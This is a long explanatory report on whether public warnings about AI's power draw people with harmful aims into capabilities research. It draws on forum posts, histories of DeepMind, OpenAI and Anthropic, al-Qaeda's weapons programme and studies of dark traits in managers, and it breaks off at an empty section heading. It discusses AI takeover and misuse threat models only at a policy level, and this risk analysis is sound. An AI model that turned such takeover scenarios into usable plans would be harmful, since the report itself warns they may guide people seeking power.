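# Are people with harmful aims drawn to AI capabilities research, and how much does it matter?

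## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI) safety, the recruitment risk is the possibility that talk of AI's power draws people with harmful aims into building it. The worry arises because warnings about AI tend to start from its power. Someone who argues that a future system could kill everyone, or give its owner control of a country, is also telling the audience what the system could be used for, and those uses may attract some listeners. One reply is that the worry is overblown. Another is that people with harmful aims already work at the leading AI laboratories, so more talk adds little to the risk.

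Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, through better training methods, new model designs or larger scale. Safety research aims to keep those systems from doing harm. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The two kinds of research overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product. The most capable models come from a small number of AI laboratories, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A common goal in the field is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, judged that AI researchers worked mainly on making systems more capable and paid little attention to the effects on society. That description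 is less accurate now that the laboratories have hired safety researchers. But it explains why people who fear AI began to ask who does capabilities research and whether anyone could persuade them to stop.

### lc's proposal

A blunt version of both replies comes from a post on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. The mood there was gloomy at the time. On 2 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, had posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on the forum (MIRI is the research institute he co-founded). Three days later a pseudonymous user, lc (2022), argued in *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like* that people who expect alignment research to fail should spend their effort on delay.

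lc reasons from Israel's policy towards Iran. Israeli strategists, in lc's telling, regard an Iranian nuclear weapon as a threat to the country's existence and do not trust missile defence to stop every warhead. So Israel also buys time: it presses its allies for sanctions, sabotages facilities and tries to get nuclear scientists to defect. The objection that Iran will have the bomb sooner or later does not move these strategists much. Later may never come, or may come after their own lifetimes, and even a short delay is worth having to the people who live through it. In the transfer to AI, alignment research takes the place of missile defence, and the counterpart of courting Iranian scientists is to persuade the researchers at the laboratories to stop.

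In the analogy, lc also answers the fear that pressure would backfire. Pressure might harden the Iranians, lc grants, but Iran is already working towards a weapon, so trying to dissuade its scientists will probably do more good than harm. This is reasonable, but pressure could still speed up Iran's work or reduce domestic opposition to it. A commenter under the post raised the second possibility, citing game-theoretic models by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita in which sanctions destroy the domestic opposition to an Iranian bomb.

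lc's proposal was nonviolent and fairly modest. An institution would talk to researchers at AI laboratories, more than once if necessary, compare different approaches to see which worked, and help those who wanted to leave find other careers. lc did not want to found it and asked readers to do so. Scholars had considered persuasion before. Baum distinguishes between extrinsic measures, which constrain or reward AI researchers from outside, and intrinsic measures, which get them to want safe and beneficial designs. He warns that outside pressure can backfire if it offends the people it targets. His examples of intrinsic measures include stigma and the use of messengers whom researchers respect. Unlike lc, who hoped researchers would stop building AI, Baum hoped to change what they build.

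lc reports testing the idea in a conversation with members of EleutherAI, a nonprofit collective that released large language models of a kind OpenAI had not released. lc joined the group's chat server and argued politely for about an hour with the researcher Leo Gao and a few others. Most of them already accepted that AGI was dangerous. By the end, some conceded that the group should not have published a blog post on rotary embeddings, a technique for representing the position of each word in a text. Some also admitted to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing "cool stuff", however dangerous. Soon afterwards, the group began to use its models for alignment research.

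This is weak evidence that outreach works, and lc admits to not knowing whether the talk did lasting good. EleutherAI had already hinted at the change of course in its own post, and its members were unusually receptive. When a commenter pointed out that most capabilities researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI did not share those members' views, lc agreed that the approach would need tailoring. The episode is more useful as a description of the people involved. The ones lc met liked to publish and had no wish to hurt anyone.

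### The passage about psychopaths

Near the end of the post, lc compares two audiences. If you tell people in some harmless branch of machine learning that AGI is a huge problem, a few of them may move into AGI work because it sounds exciting. Talking to people at a laboratory carries no such danger, lc writes, and no risk that "some psychopaths" will find the "power" of turning the world into paperclips intriguing. (The paperclips come from a thought experiment in which an AI with the sole goal of making paperclips uses up everything on Earth to make them.) lc adds, "They're already working at DeepMind or OpenAI." lc then writes, "Personally, I think that failure mode is overblown", but still offers outreach to laboratory staff as a way around the problem.

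It is unclear who "they" are. Grammatically, the word refers to the psychopaths, which would mean lc is claiming that people with alarming personalities already work at two named laboratories. But the whole passage is about the audience for the outreach, so "they" may just mean the people it would try to persuade. The comments under the post support this milder reading. lc defends the plan there by describing the staff of the private laboratories as almost all of one type, the "systematizing nerd" who is more likely than most to worry about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Someone who believed that psychopaths had filled the laboratories would be unlikely to write that, or to expect an hour of polite argument to help.

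On either reading, the sentence is advice about whom to talk to. You cannot recruit a person who has already joined. That is close to a truism, and it protects the plan only so far as the message stays inside the building. A campaign large enough to reach every leading researcher would have an audience outside the laboratories too, as lc's post itself did: it collected 678 points, against 377 for the next most popular LessWrong post of April 2022. (Readers award points to a post as a whole, so the score says little about what they made of two sentences in it.)

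lc also doesn't claim that further recruits would be harmless. Hiring another psychopath could add to the harm even at a laboratory that already employs some. People who cite the psychopaths already at the laboratories as a reason not to worry about attracting more are adding a claim of their own, which needs a separate argument.

lc's remark that the worry is overblown is a separate, broader opinion, since it also covers talking to outsiders. lc gives no evidence for either remark. The passage mentions no incident or survey and names no individual. One commenter disputed the claim that the plan had no such downside, arguing that calling AGI dangerous already amounts to calling it powerful.

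### The worry that lc was answering

lc treats the recruitment worry as something readers will have met before, and other writers have put it more directly. Tamsin Leake, who heads research at a small alignment group called Orthogonal, thinks, though without certainty, that publicity for AI's power does more harm by inspiring people to build it than good by frightening them. In *How not to write the cookbook of doom*, another LessWrong post, the fear is that a step-by-step account of an AI takeover could influence a reader who is malicious "or just cares less about safety". *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* has a darker version, in which power tends to go to people who signal ruthlessness and trample others on the way up, so that a sound public understanding of AI risk would also inform the worst of them. That last argument concerns whoever commands a state or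 a large institution, and it could be right even if no one with harmful aims ever applied for a research job.

The share of people with harmful aims could also rise because well-meaning people stay away. In Marginal Revolution's *A brief observation on AGI risk and employee selection (from my email)* (2023), a post on an economics blog, a reader called Ben R. argues that a stigma on AI research would discourage thoughtful and prosocial people and leave the field to "malevolent actors". Critics of lc's plan similarly feared that only the conscientious would quit. Ben R. gives no more evidence than lc does, but his argument shows that a warning vivid enough to repel decent recruits could do damage even if it attracted nobody with harmful aims.

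Formal research on AI and malice has mostly concerned people who misuse AI systems. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) uses "malicious use" to mean repurposing a general-purpose system for harm, which a user can do without working at a laboratory. *Unethical Research* (2016), an early paper on how someone might deliberately create a malevolent AI, observed that the scientific literature had not addressed intentional malice in design. The claim that people with harmful aims are drawn to capabilities research has therefore developed largely in forum posts, and testing it requires evidence from related subjects.

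### Four questions

The exchange between lc and the people who worry about recruitment runs together several questions:

- Does talk of AI's power attract people to capabilities research?
- Do the people it attracts have harmful aims?
- Do people with harmful aims already work at the laboratories?
- If they do, does one more make a difference?

The recruitment risk is roughly *N × p × h*, where *N* is the number of extra people that talk of AI's power brings into capabilities research, *p* is the share of them who have harmful aims, and *h* is the expected harm that each such person adds, given everyone who is already there. To use invented numbers, if there were 1,000 extra researchers and one in 200 had harmful aims, there would be five recruits with harmful aims, and the size of the risk would then depend on *h*.

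The number of harmful people already inside is not a factor in the product. It matters only through its effect on *h*, which it could raise or lower. If a single malicious employee could do all the damage, the next one adds little. If damage requires accomplices, or access to several systems that no one person can reach, the next one may add more than the last. Showing that some psychopaths work at OpenAI is therefore not enough to show that *h* is small. lc also does not say whether "overblown" means that few people would respond to the talk, that nearly all who respond would be harmless, or that a handful of bad recruits would change nothing.

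### What counts as a harmful aim

In this report, a person has harmful aims if they want to hurt others, or want power over others without regard for their interests. Four other kinds of people could do great damage from inside a laboratory, and writers on the subject often group them with people who have harmful aims.

Reckless people do not want anyone hurt, but they misjudge the danger or do not think about it. Baum (2016) observed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that some researchers who aim to build superintelligence focus on the task in front of them and give little thought to wider consequences. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats recklessness as potentially just as dangerous as malice. In its example, a team hoping to save lives releases an AI system with biological research abilities, which gives a tool to someone who wants a bioweapon. When many groups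 can each make such a release, the least cautious group may decide the outcome for everyone. The EleutherAI members who confessed to lc fit this category, if they fit any.

Ambitious developers see the danger but go ahead because of what they stand to gain. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes developers who proceed because they think the risk is lower from those who accept more risk in return for profit, power or an edge over competitors. In April 2026, after an alleged arson attack on his home, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the idea of "being the one to control AGI" makes people do crazy things, according to PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* (2026). He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has sole control of it, which The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* also reports. Altman has a stake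 in how the public sees his industry, and his remark proves nothing about any particular person's motives, but it does illustrate the boundary between ambition and harmful aims. Someone who wants to control AGI because they trust themselves to use it well for everyone is ambitious, perhaps dangerously so. They have harmful aims once they stop caring what happens to everyone else, though outsiders can find it very hard to tell the difference.

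A spy takes or keeps a job in order to pass secrets to a government or a rival company. The secret might be a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. Spies may act for money, out of loyalty or under threat, and need not wish harm on anyone. The consequences of the theft depend on who receives the secret. Talk of AI's power could produce more spies by persuading intelligence services that AI laboratories are worth spying on, but that has little to do with the personality of job applicants.

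Other people would accept human extinction on principle, for instance because they think AI systems would be worthy successors to humanity. They could do as much harm as anyone on this list, but they belong in a separate category because they hold a moral view, which they may have reached without cruelty or any desire to rule. Screening applicants for callousness or a domineering manner would miss them.

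### Dark traits

Such a search would look for what psychologists call dark traits. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and entitlement. Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of remorse with impulsive behaviour. Machiavellianism is a cynical readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends, and sadism is pleasure in the suffering of others. Researchers usually measure these traits with questionnaires that score people along a scale. Most people have a little of each trait, and a few have a lot. When lc writes "psychopaths", the word is an everyday insult, not a clinical finding.

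A trait is a tendency to feel and act in certain ways across many situations, while an aim is a result that someone is trying to bring about. People with dark traits don't always have harmful aims. A narcissist may want above all to be the person who cured cancer, and a callous engineer may want nothing from the job except the salary. A warm and conscientious person, meanwhile, can set out to put a small group in permanent control of everyone else, out of loyalty to a cause. Sadism is the closest to being an aim in itself, because the sadist enjoys the harm. A high score on the other three traits makes harmful aims more likely, but how much more likely would have to be measured. If dark traits are common in some line of work, we can't tell from that alone how many of the people who have them mean any harm.

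## Does warning that AI is powerful draw people into building it?

A warning adds to *N*, the number of extra people in capabilities research, only if someone hears it and comes to believe that AI will be powerful. They must also miss the part about danger, reject it, or decide that it is a reason to build AI themselves. And they need a way to act, such as changing jobs, founding a company or paying other people to do the work. Most listeners will not meet all these conditions. The worry is that belief in AI's power spreads more easily than belief in its danger, so some people act only on the first belief.

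Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a hypothetical example in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, on his blog Cold Takes. You want a friend to care about AI risk, so you plan to argue that AI could become very powerful within your lifetimes and that building it carelessly could be dangerous. You begin with the power, because your friend won't worry about a weak technology. But that claim is easier to understand, and your friend accepts it before they understand the danger. They then set out to help people or countries they like build powerful AI first.

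Karnofsky says the friend has adopted a "competition" frame, in which the main question is who builds powerful AI. He wanted the friend to adopt a "caution" frame, in which a rush to build it could leave everyone worse off. He thinks starting with the danger doesn't solve the problem, because "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful and important". He says he has seen something like this happen in several significant cases but declines to describe them, so readers can't check how closely they fit. He worries most about government officials, especially in national security, who he expects to conclude that if AI is dangerous, their country must build it first.

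People who understand the danger, unlike the friend in the story, can also end up building AI. In the comments under lc's post, one reader argued that the first AGI would probably determine the outcome for everyone, so building a friendly one first was an alternative to stopping research. Another described a "trap" in which the more you think about preventing bad outcomes, the more you need to understand current AI, and the best way to understand it is to try to improve it. The EleutherAI members whom lc met had also accepted the danger and kept releasing models. Karnofsky's remedy is to explain the risk more fully, but it isn't clear that this would have stopped any of these people.

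The commenter who told lc that "AGI is dangerous" contains "AGI is powerful" had a more technical reason for concern. To argue that AGI would kill everyone by default, you have to argue that undiscovered algorithms could work across many domains and produce large jumps in ability, without any controllable connection to the system's goals. A researcher who follows this argument learns that such algorithms may be worth looking for. Someone who had been adjusting existing methods to gain a few points on benchmarks might start trying to build AGI. That would speed up dangerous work even if nobody changed employer, so warning people who already work at a laboratory is not automatically safe. But OpenAI and DeepMind had already declared AGI their goal, and most of their researchers had little need for a critic to suggest it. The concern applies more to researchers elsewhere who had not thought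 of general intelligence as something they could work towards.

The claim that AI's power is the easy half of the warning to accept also has exceptions. Another LessWrong user describes clever, technically minded friends who dismiss AI risk because they don't believe AI will be capable of much. Arguments rarely change their minds, though letting them try a good coding tool sometimes does. The user adds that a disturbing number of people, once convinced, fail to think through the consequences. If that experience is typical, using AI products convinces people of AI's power more effectively than warnings do.

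### Attention hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason why a warning might help someone with harmful aims even if it contains no secrets. He defines an attention hazard as a case in which merely drawing attention to a potent idea or piece of data increases risk, even though it is already "known". An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm for the ones most likely to work. If defenders talk mostly about viral attacks, the adversary may infer that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals. The better the defenders are at identifying their own greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to the adversary.

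In the case of AI, the argument concerns people who already want to hurt or dominate others but have not settled on a method. Hearing well-informed people say that AI could overthrow governments helps them find one sooner. The same paper describes an idea hazard, in which a general idea creates risk even without detailed instructions. Bostrom observes that merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible can make someone else more likely to set out to build one. A warning about future AI is weaker evidence than a demonstration, since the speaker may be wrong, but it could have a similar effect on a listener who trusts the speaker's judgement.

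Silence also has risks. Bostrom points out that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that the idea is valuable. AI researchers would also attract attention if they suddenly refused to discuss takeover. Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious attention hazards and the other hazards in his typology are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He says that anyone drawing policy conclusions would have to answer those questions first.

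### One strong builder against many frightened listeners

Leake argues against publicity because one sufficiently strong builder is enough to kill everyone, while the people frightened by a warning would have to stop every builder. So a warning could frighten a hundred listeners for each one it inspired to build AI and still do more harm than good.

A warning's effect on the overall risk depends on what people do in response. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five groups are building advanced AI, and each independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If a warning inspires five more such groups, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If it also frightens a thousand people into refusing to work on AI, that figure barely changes. But if those people win a law that halves each group's risk, it falls back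 to about 4.9%.

The answer therefore depends on whether frightened listeners can affect all the builders at once. Leake expects them to find this very hard. One reader disagreed in a discussion of similar arguments on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that publicity might add to capabilities research at first but would add far more people who want to slow that research down, and that they could get laws passed. Karnofsky thinks that without any efforts to raise awareness, the world might have more time before dangerous AI arrives, but almost nobody would know about the major risks or be working on them. On balance, that seems worse to him.

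Leake also claims that if nobody tells the public how powerful AI is, the people who know will mostly be those who thought hard about AI on their own, and that they are more likely to see why they shouldn't build it. This is plausible for careless people but less convincing for people with harmful aims, since a ruthless person can think hard too and may have more reason than most to look for new sources of power. Leake's main argument doesn't require anyone to be malicious, because an unaligned AI could kill everyone whatever its builders had hoped for.

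### The founding of the AI laboratories

The founders of the leading laboratories heard the warnings early, and some of them repeated the warnings in public.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In his doctoral thesis two years earlier, Legg had written that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring great prosperity. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he ranked AI as his number one risk for the century. Hassabis and Legg got to know the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers. Hassabis and Legg had already been interested in machine intelligence for years by then, so the community that worried about AI may have influenced them more by helping them find money than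 by giving them the idea.

Warnings seem to have mattered more at OpenAI. In 2014 Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and said AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Early in 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. (Google had bought DeepMind the year before.) They announced OpenAI in December. Altman reasoned much as Karnofsky's friend did, except that Altman had plainly heard about the danger.

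Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks Musk's safety concerns, by leading to the founding of OpenAI, probably did more to advance AGI than all earlier advocacy by enthusiasts like the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In Kulveit's account, the case for doom includes two claims that also encourage a race: AI will become incredibly powerful within our lifetimes, and someone is very likely to build it. He says a certain type of person who believes both feels pulled to take part, because it seems much better to have a careful, pro-human developer in front.

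Altman made a similar claim in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a prominent critic, and he had an interest in showing that the critic had helped create the industry he condemned. But he was in a good position to know why he and his colleagues started OpenAI.

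Kulveit's ranking of Musk above every enthusiast is harder to assess, and it is a guess, because it depends on what would have happened without OpenAI. Google already employed many of the best researchers in the field, and in 2017 they published the transformer, the model design behind today's large language models. But OpenAI bet early on making language models much larger, and its release of ChatGPT in 2022 pushed competitors to move faster. It is reasonable to think that warnings helped bring about OpenAI and that OpenAI sped up the development of powerful AI.

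Anthropic fits the same pattern. Former OpenAI employees led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded it in 2021. The company has publicly explained that powerful AI is coming regardless, so it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Its founders were already doing AI research, so they are weak evidence that warnings bring new people into the field, but they did add another competitor at the frontier.

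These founders said they wanted to protect people from AI, to stop a rival from controlling it, or both. Neither is a harmful aim as defined earlier. But their statements are weak evidence of their motives, because someone who wanted power for its own sake would also have good reason to describe the project as a way of protecting humanity. Altman's email is slightly better evidence than a press release, since he didn't write it for the public, but he had reason to choose an argument that would appeal to the recipient, a wealthy man who feared Google.

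Fear of AI's power can also lead to a struggle over who controls it. In September 2017, during negotiations over OpenAI's structure, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk for himself and fellow co-founder Greg Brockman. He recalled Musk's fear that Hassabis would create an AGI dictatorship, and objected that the structure under discussion would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. All of them had said they wanted to keep AGI out of the wrong hands, but they disagreed about whose hands those were. The episode suggests that people who enter the field to prevent a concentration of power may come to want a lot of power themselves, though it doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI had harmful aims.

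The history of the AI laboratories supports the claim that warnings attract builders, including a few with enough money and talent to change the field, but it offers much less evidence that warnings attract people with harmful aims.

### Al-Qaeda and the enemy's warnings

A better-documented case of warnings reaching people who certainly had harmful aims concerns biological and chemical weapons. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Mohammed Atef, al-Qaeda's military commander, about a book he had been reading. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes from the message. Al-Zawahiri said the enemy had begun thinking about such weapons before the First World War. Dangerous as the weapons were, he wrote, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had kept voicing the fear that such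 weapons were simple to make from materials that were easy to get.

The message came from a computer that the Wall Street Journal obtained in Kabul after the fall of the Taliban. The website 911plus reproduces the same passage from journalist Peter Bergen's book *The Osama bin Laden I Know*. Bergen's excerpt comes from the same computer, so it confirms the wording but is not independent evidence that al-Zawahiri's explanation was true.

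Al-Qaeda acted on its interest. After studying Western biomedical books and publications, al-Zawahiri and Atef started a chemical and biological weapons programme in May 1999, about a month after the message. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, they called it "al-Zabadi", or "Yogurt", and gave it a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Al Qaeda is said to focus again on WMD* that al-Zawahiri chose an operative known as Abu Khabab to run an unconventional weapons programme of the same name, and that he had made "significant progress" within months, according to al-Qaeda's computer files. American authorities later judged from materials found in Afghanistan that al-Qaeda had been only a few years away from an anthrax weapon.

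This is very close to what Bostrom describes. Al-Qaeda had many possible ways of killing people, and al-Zawahiri said it turned its attention to some of them because its enemies had publicly expressed concern about them. He was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent the story.

But his "only" is hard to square with al-Qaeda's history. Harmouch (2026) describes weapons of mass destruction as a longstanding ambition of the group, whose leaders regarded acquiring them as an obligation years before the attacks of 2001. Bin Laden called it a religious duty. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* draws on a manuscript by a man who claimed to have sat on al-Qaeda's leadership council. In his account, the group first wanted such weapons to deter the United States, and sought nuclear ones first because it thought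 they would deter best. The manuscript's authorship is uncertain, but together these accounts suggest that the warnings steered an ambition al-Qaeda already had towards cheaper weapons.

Another weakness of the comparison with AI is that, according to al-Zawahiri, the enemy's warnings had emphasised that the weapons were easy to make. Nobody says that about the most capable AI models, which require enormous computing power and large teams of specialists. A terrorist who reads that AI is dangerous cannot start a competitive laboratory for $4,000, and getting hired by an existing one usually takes years of training. Using an existing model is much quicker. The memo is therefore better evidence that warnings could encourage malicious people to misuse AI than that warnings could draw them into capabilities research. The comparison is closer for a government or a very rich person, who could pay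 others to do the research.

### Does another warning add anything in 2026?

Much of the argument about publicity dates from a time when few people outside the field took AGI seriously. lc, for example, wrote before ChatGPT existed. As of 2026, hundreds of millions of people have used AI products, AI companies announce their revenues and investments, and governments treat AI as a source of national power. Someone who wants to work on a powerful technology can therefore learn that AI is one without hearing it from a pessimist.

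Even some people who worry about publicity attribute much of it to products. Leake's biggest criticism of OpenAI is that it turned its models into widely available products and created "a giant public frenzy" about them. Kulveit thinks ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably did more to spread worry about AI than all the earlier safety outreach combined. If products do most to spread the worry, they presumably also do most to spread belief in AI's power, and warnings would then account for only a small share of new recruits.

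In the earlier invented example, five of the 1,000 extra researchers had harmful aims. Suppose products, salaries and news coverage would have brought in 990 of the 1,000 anyway, so that warnings are responsible for the other ten. At the same rate, the expected number of those ten with harmful aims is 0.05. Even if such aims were ten times as common among them, it would be only 0.5.

Bostrom argues that further discussion of an idea can create or aggravate an attention hazard by making the idea more salient, so a warning could do harm even if its content is already public. This matters most where warnings and advertisements emphasise different things. A company selling a coding assistant has no reason to describe how its owner might use a later model to take over a country. A safety researcher might describe this, and a reader who dreams of ruling others would find the researcher's account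 more interesting. Bostrom also warns that vivid writing can evoke mental states that a dry account would not. A general statement that AI is powerful probably attracts few additional people in 2026, but a detailed and exciting story about using it to seize power could still attract some.

Karnofsky tried to limit the danger in his own writing. He titled his series on AI "most important century" partly because he expected the long time frame to be less exciting to the people he was most worried about. He introduced misaligned AI before discussing how soon powerful AI might arrive, and he appeared on podcasts only when invited. He recommends explaining how an AI could turn on its builders, which gives a listener who wants to win the race a selfish reason to slow down. The same explanation should also deter some people with harmful aims, since a would-be dictator has no use for an AI that nobody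 can control. It would not deter someone who was confident of keeping control or who wanted destruction.

Neither Karnofsky nor Leake supports the case with a survey or an experiment. A useful experiment would randomly assign computer science students to read a general warning, a detailed explanation of misalignment, a description of AI's commercial promise, or something unrelated. Researchers would then track which jobs the students applied for, because a student who says AI sounds interesting may never join a laboratory. Such a study could estimate *N*, but the share with harmful aims would be hard to measure. If one student in 200 had such aims, a sample of 2,000 would contain about ten, spread over four groups, and they would be unlikely to admit it on a questionnaire.

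## Do people with dark traits choose work that offers power?

Even if talk of AI's power draws few people into the field, harmful aims could be more common among them than in the general population. People choose jobs partly for what the jobs offer, and someone who wants to dominate others may be especially interested in work that seems to offer power. Harmful aims are hard to measure directly, so most of the evidence comes from studies of dark traits (narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism) in managers and students.

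Many of these studies look at people who already have power, which makes the results hard to interpret. If a group of leaders is ruthless, ruthless people may have been keener to lead. But they may also have been no keener than anyone else and just better at getting leadership positions, or the job may have made them ruthless. Only the first explanation is relevant to who would apply to an AI laboratory.

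### The argument from dictators

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that malevolent people often rise to power. Their main examples are Hitler, Mao and Stalin. They call people "malevolent" only if they clearly have at least some dark traits to a very high degree, because many people show mild forms of these traits. They suggest that people with raised levels of these traits might also be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. Machiavellian and narcissistic people are often obsessed with power and fame, and their traits may also help them gain both.

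A list of dictators isn't enough to judge how strong this tendency is. We would also need to know how many equally malevolent people never sought power, and how many leaders have no such traits. Althaus and Baumann also point out that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good.

Jim Buhler extended the argument to AGI. The malevolent person he has in mind could be a politician, a spy or a hacker, but also a researcher at a leading laboratory. He argues that malevolent people are more likely than others to want influence over AGI because people with their traits tend to seek power. He adds that men dominate both AI and politics, and that dark traits are more common in men. He thinks a malevolent person in control of AGI would be far more dangerous than a merely irresponsible one, because they would be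 more willing to risk extinction, might try to bring about something even worse, and would probably try to lock their values into the system permanently.

Buhler also lists reasons to doubt that malevolence deserves special attention. Ordinary security and regulation might stop many malevolent people anyway, a badly built AI could cause a catastrophe without any malice, and drawing attention to the danger might increase it. He had spent only a few weeks on the subject, and he thought these objections might be as strong as the case for giving it special attention. His claim about who wants to influence AGI relies on Althaus and Baumann's evidence, so it adds no independent support to their argument. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its profile *Risks from malevolent actors*, considers it unclear how large the problem is compared with others and knows of very little work on it.

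### Psychopathy among managers

*Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) is one of the few studies to assess managers face to face. Paul Babiak, a consultant, scored 203 managers and professionals at seven companies in the United States on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a clinical scale that runs from 0 to 40. He drew on interviews, personnel files and conversations with colleagues. Eight people (3.9%) scored 30 or more, the usual threshold for psychopathy in research. The researchers converted the scores to a shorter version of the scale to compare them with the public. On that version, 3% of the corporate sample reached the equivalent threshold, compared with 0.2% of a large community sample.

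That is a fifteenfold difference, but 3% of 203 is only six people. Chance could produce six if the true share were anywhere between roughly 1% and 6%, though even 1% would be five times the community figure. The companies had also chosen these people for management training, so they weren't a random sample of managers. Babiak scored them himself. He went over some of the scores with his co-author Robert Hare, but no second rater assessed the managers independently.

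The other results don't suggest that psychopathy helps people rise. The average score was slightly lower in the corporate sample than in the community sample, so the companies had a few extreme scorers in a group that otherwise scored low. Psychopathy had almost no relationship with rank (a correlation of 0.02, where 0 means none and 1 a perfect one). Colleagues tended to rate high scorers as good communicators but very poor team players, and bosses gave them worse appraisals.

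*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined earlier studies of psychopathic tendencies and leadership, covering 92 independent samples, according to the American Psychological Association's summary. It found that people with such tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and less likely to be seen as effective ones. Men with these tendencies were more likely to become leaders, but women with them were less likely to be chosen. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that nothing suggested psychopaths filled every executive suite. WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* describes a study of six chief executives involved in historic fraud cases, who scored above the population average on Babiak's scale but below the threshold for psychopathy.

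The small link with leadership also may not come from the nastier parts of psychopathy. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* (Lilienfeld, Latzman and colleagues, 2014) analysed an online questionnaire from 3,388 people who had found it through a magazine article called "Wisdom from Psychopaths". People with higher scores were moderately more likely to have held leadership or management positions, especially if they scored high on fearless dominance, a part of the questionnaire that covers social and physical boldness and freedom from anxiety. Some psychologists don't think boldness belongs in the definition of psychopathy, and a bold person can be kind. The sample is also a poor guide to the public, since readers chose to take a test of their own psychopathic traits.

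Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2014), in *Narcissism and Leadership*, combined earlier studies and found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders but no better at leading. Extraversion could explain the link, since narcissists tend to be outgoing and outgoing people tend to become leaders. People with dark traits may therefore become leaders because they are bold and sociable, qualities they share with many people who mean no harm.

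*Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* cites some evidence that narcissism is also linked to the motivation to lead. The paper notes that Landay and colleagues found a link between psychopathy and the number of leadership positions people had held, but not between psychopathy and whether peers saw them as leaders. We would expect this if psychopathic people pursued leadership positions more eagerly than others, but it could also be because they are good at impressing the people who appoint leaders.

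### What holding office demands

Leaders may also behave ruthlessly because their position requires it. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 forum post, argues that a dictator who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy them off, crush rivals and suppress the public, whatever he would personally prefer. If so, his conduct in office is poor evidence of what he wanted before he took power. ("CEV" stands for coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what a person would want after learning everything relevant and reflecting on it for a very long time.)

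The author also argues that reaching the top requires far more competence than malice, and guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil. If that is right, about 14 million of Russia's roughly 140 million people are at least as evil as he is. Almost none of them came close to running the country, so something other than malice must explain most of why Putin did.

Several commenters disagreed. One argued that plenty of people enjoy power over others for its own sake, including the power to terrorise them. Another described acquaintances who "relish crushing others' wills" and said that many of them had won scholarships through interviews that selected for leadership potential. These are anecdotes, but there are also historical cases of cruelty that the demands of office don't explain. Althaus and Baumann recount that Hitler had the executions of the men who plotted against him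 in 1944 filmed and, according to Albert Speer, had the film shown again and again. Rewatching the deaths did not help him stay in power, though the executions themselves may have. Althaus and Baumann also point out that Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did much less harm.

Althaus and Baumann accept that power tends to corrupt, and that people who are reluctant to murder and betray are at a disadvantage in a violent, unstable country. Both effects would fill high office with ruthless people even if gentle people had been equally keen to enter politics, so the traits of dictators are weaker evidence about who applies for a job. These effects have some relevance to the head of an AI laboratory, who has to fend off competitors and may have to survive boardroom fights, but little to a newly hired researcher, who doesn't need to be ruthless to keep the job.

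### Students who have not started yet

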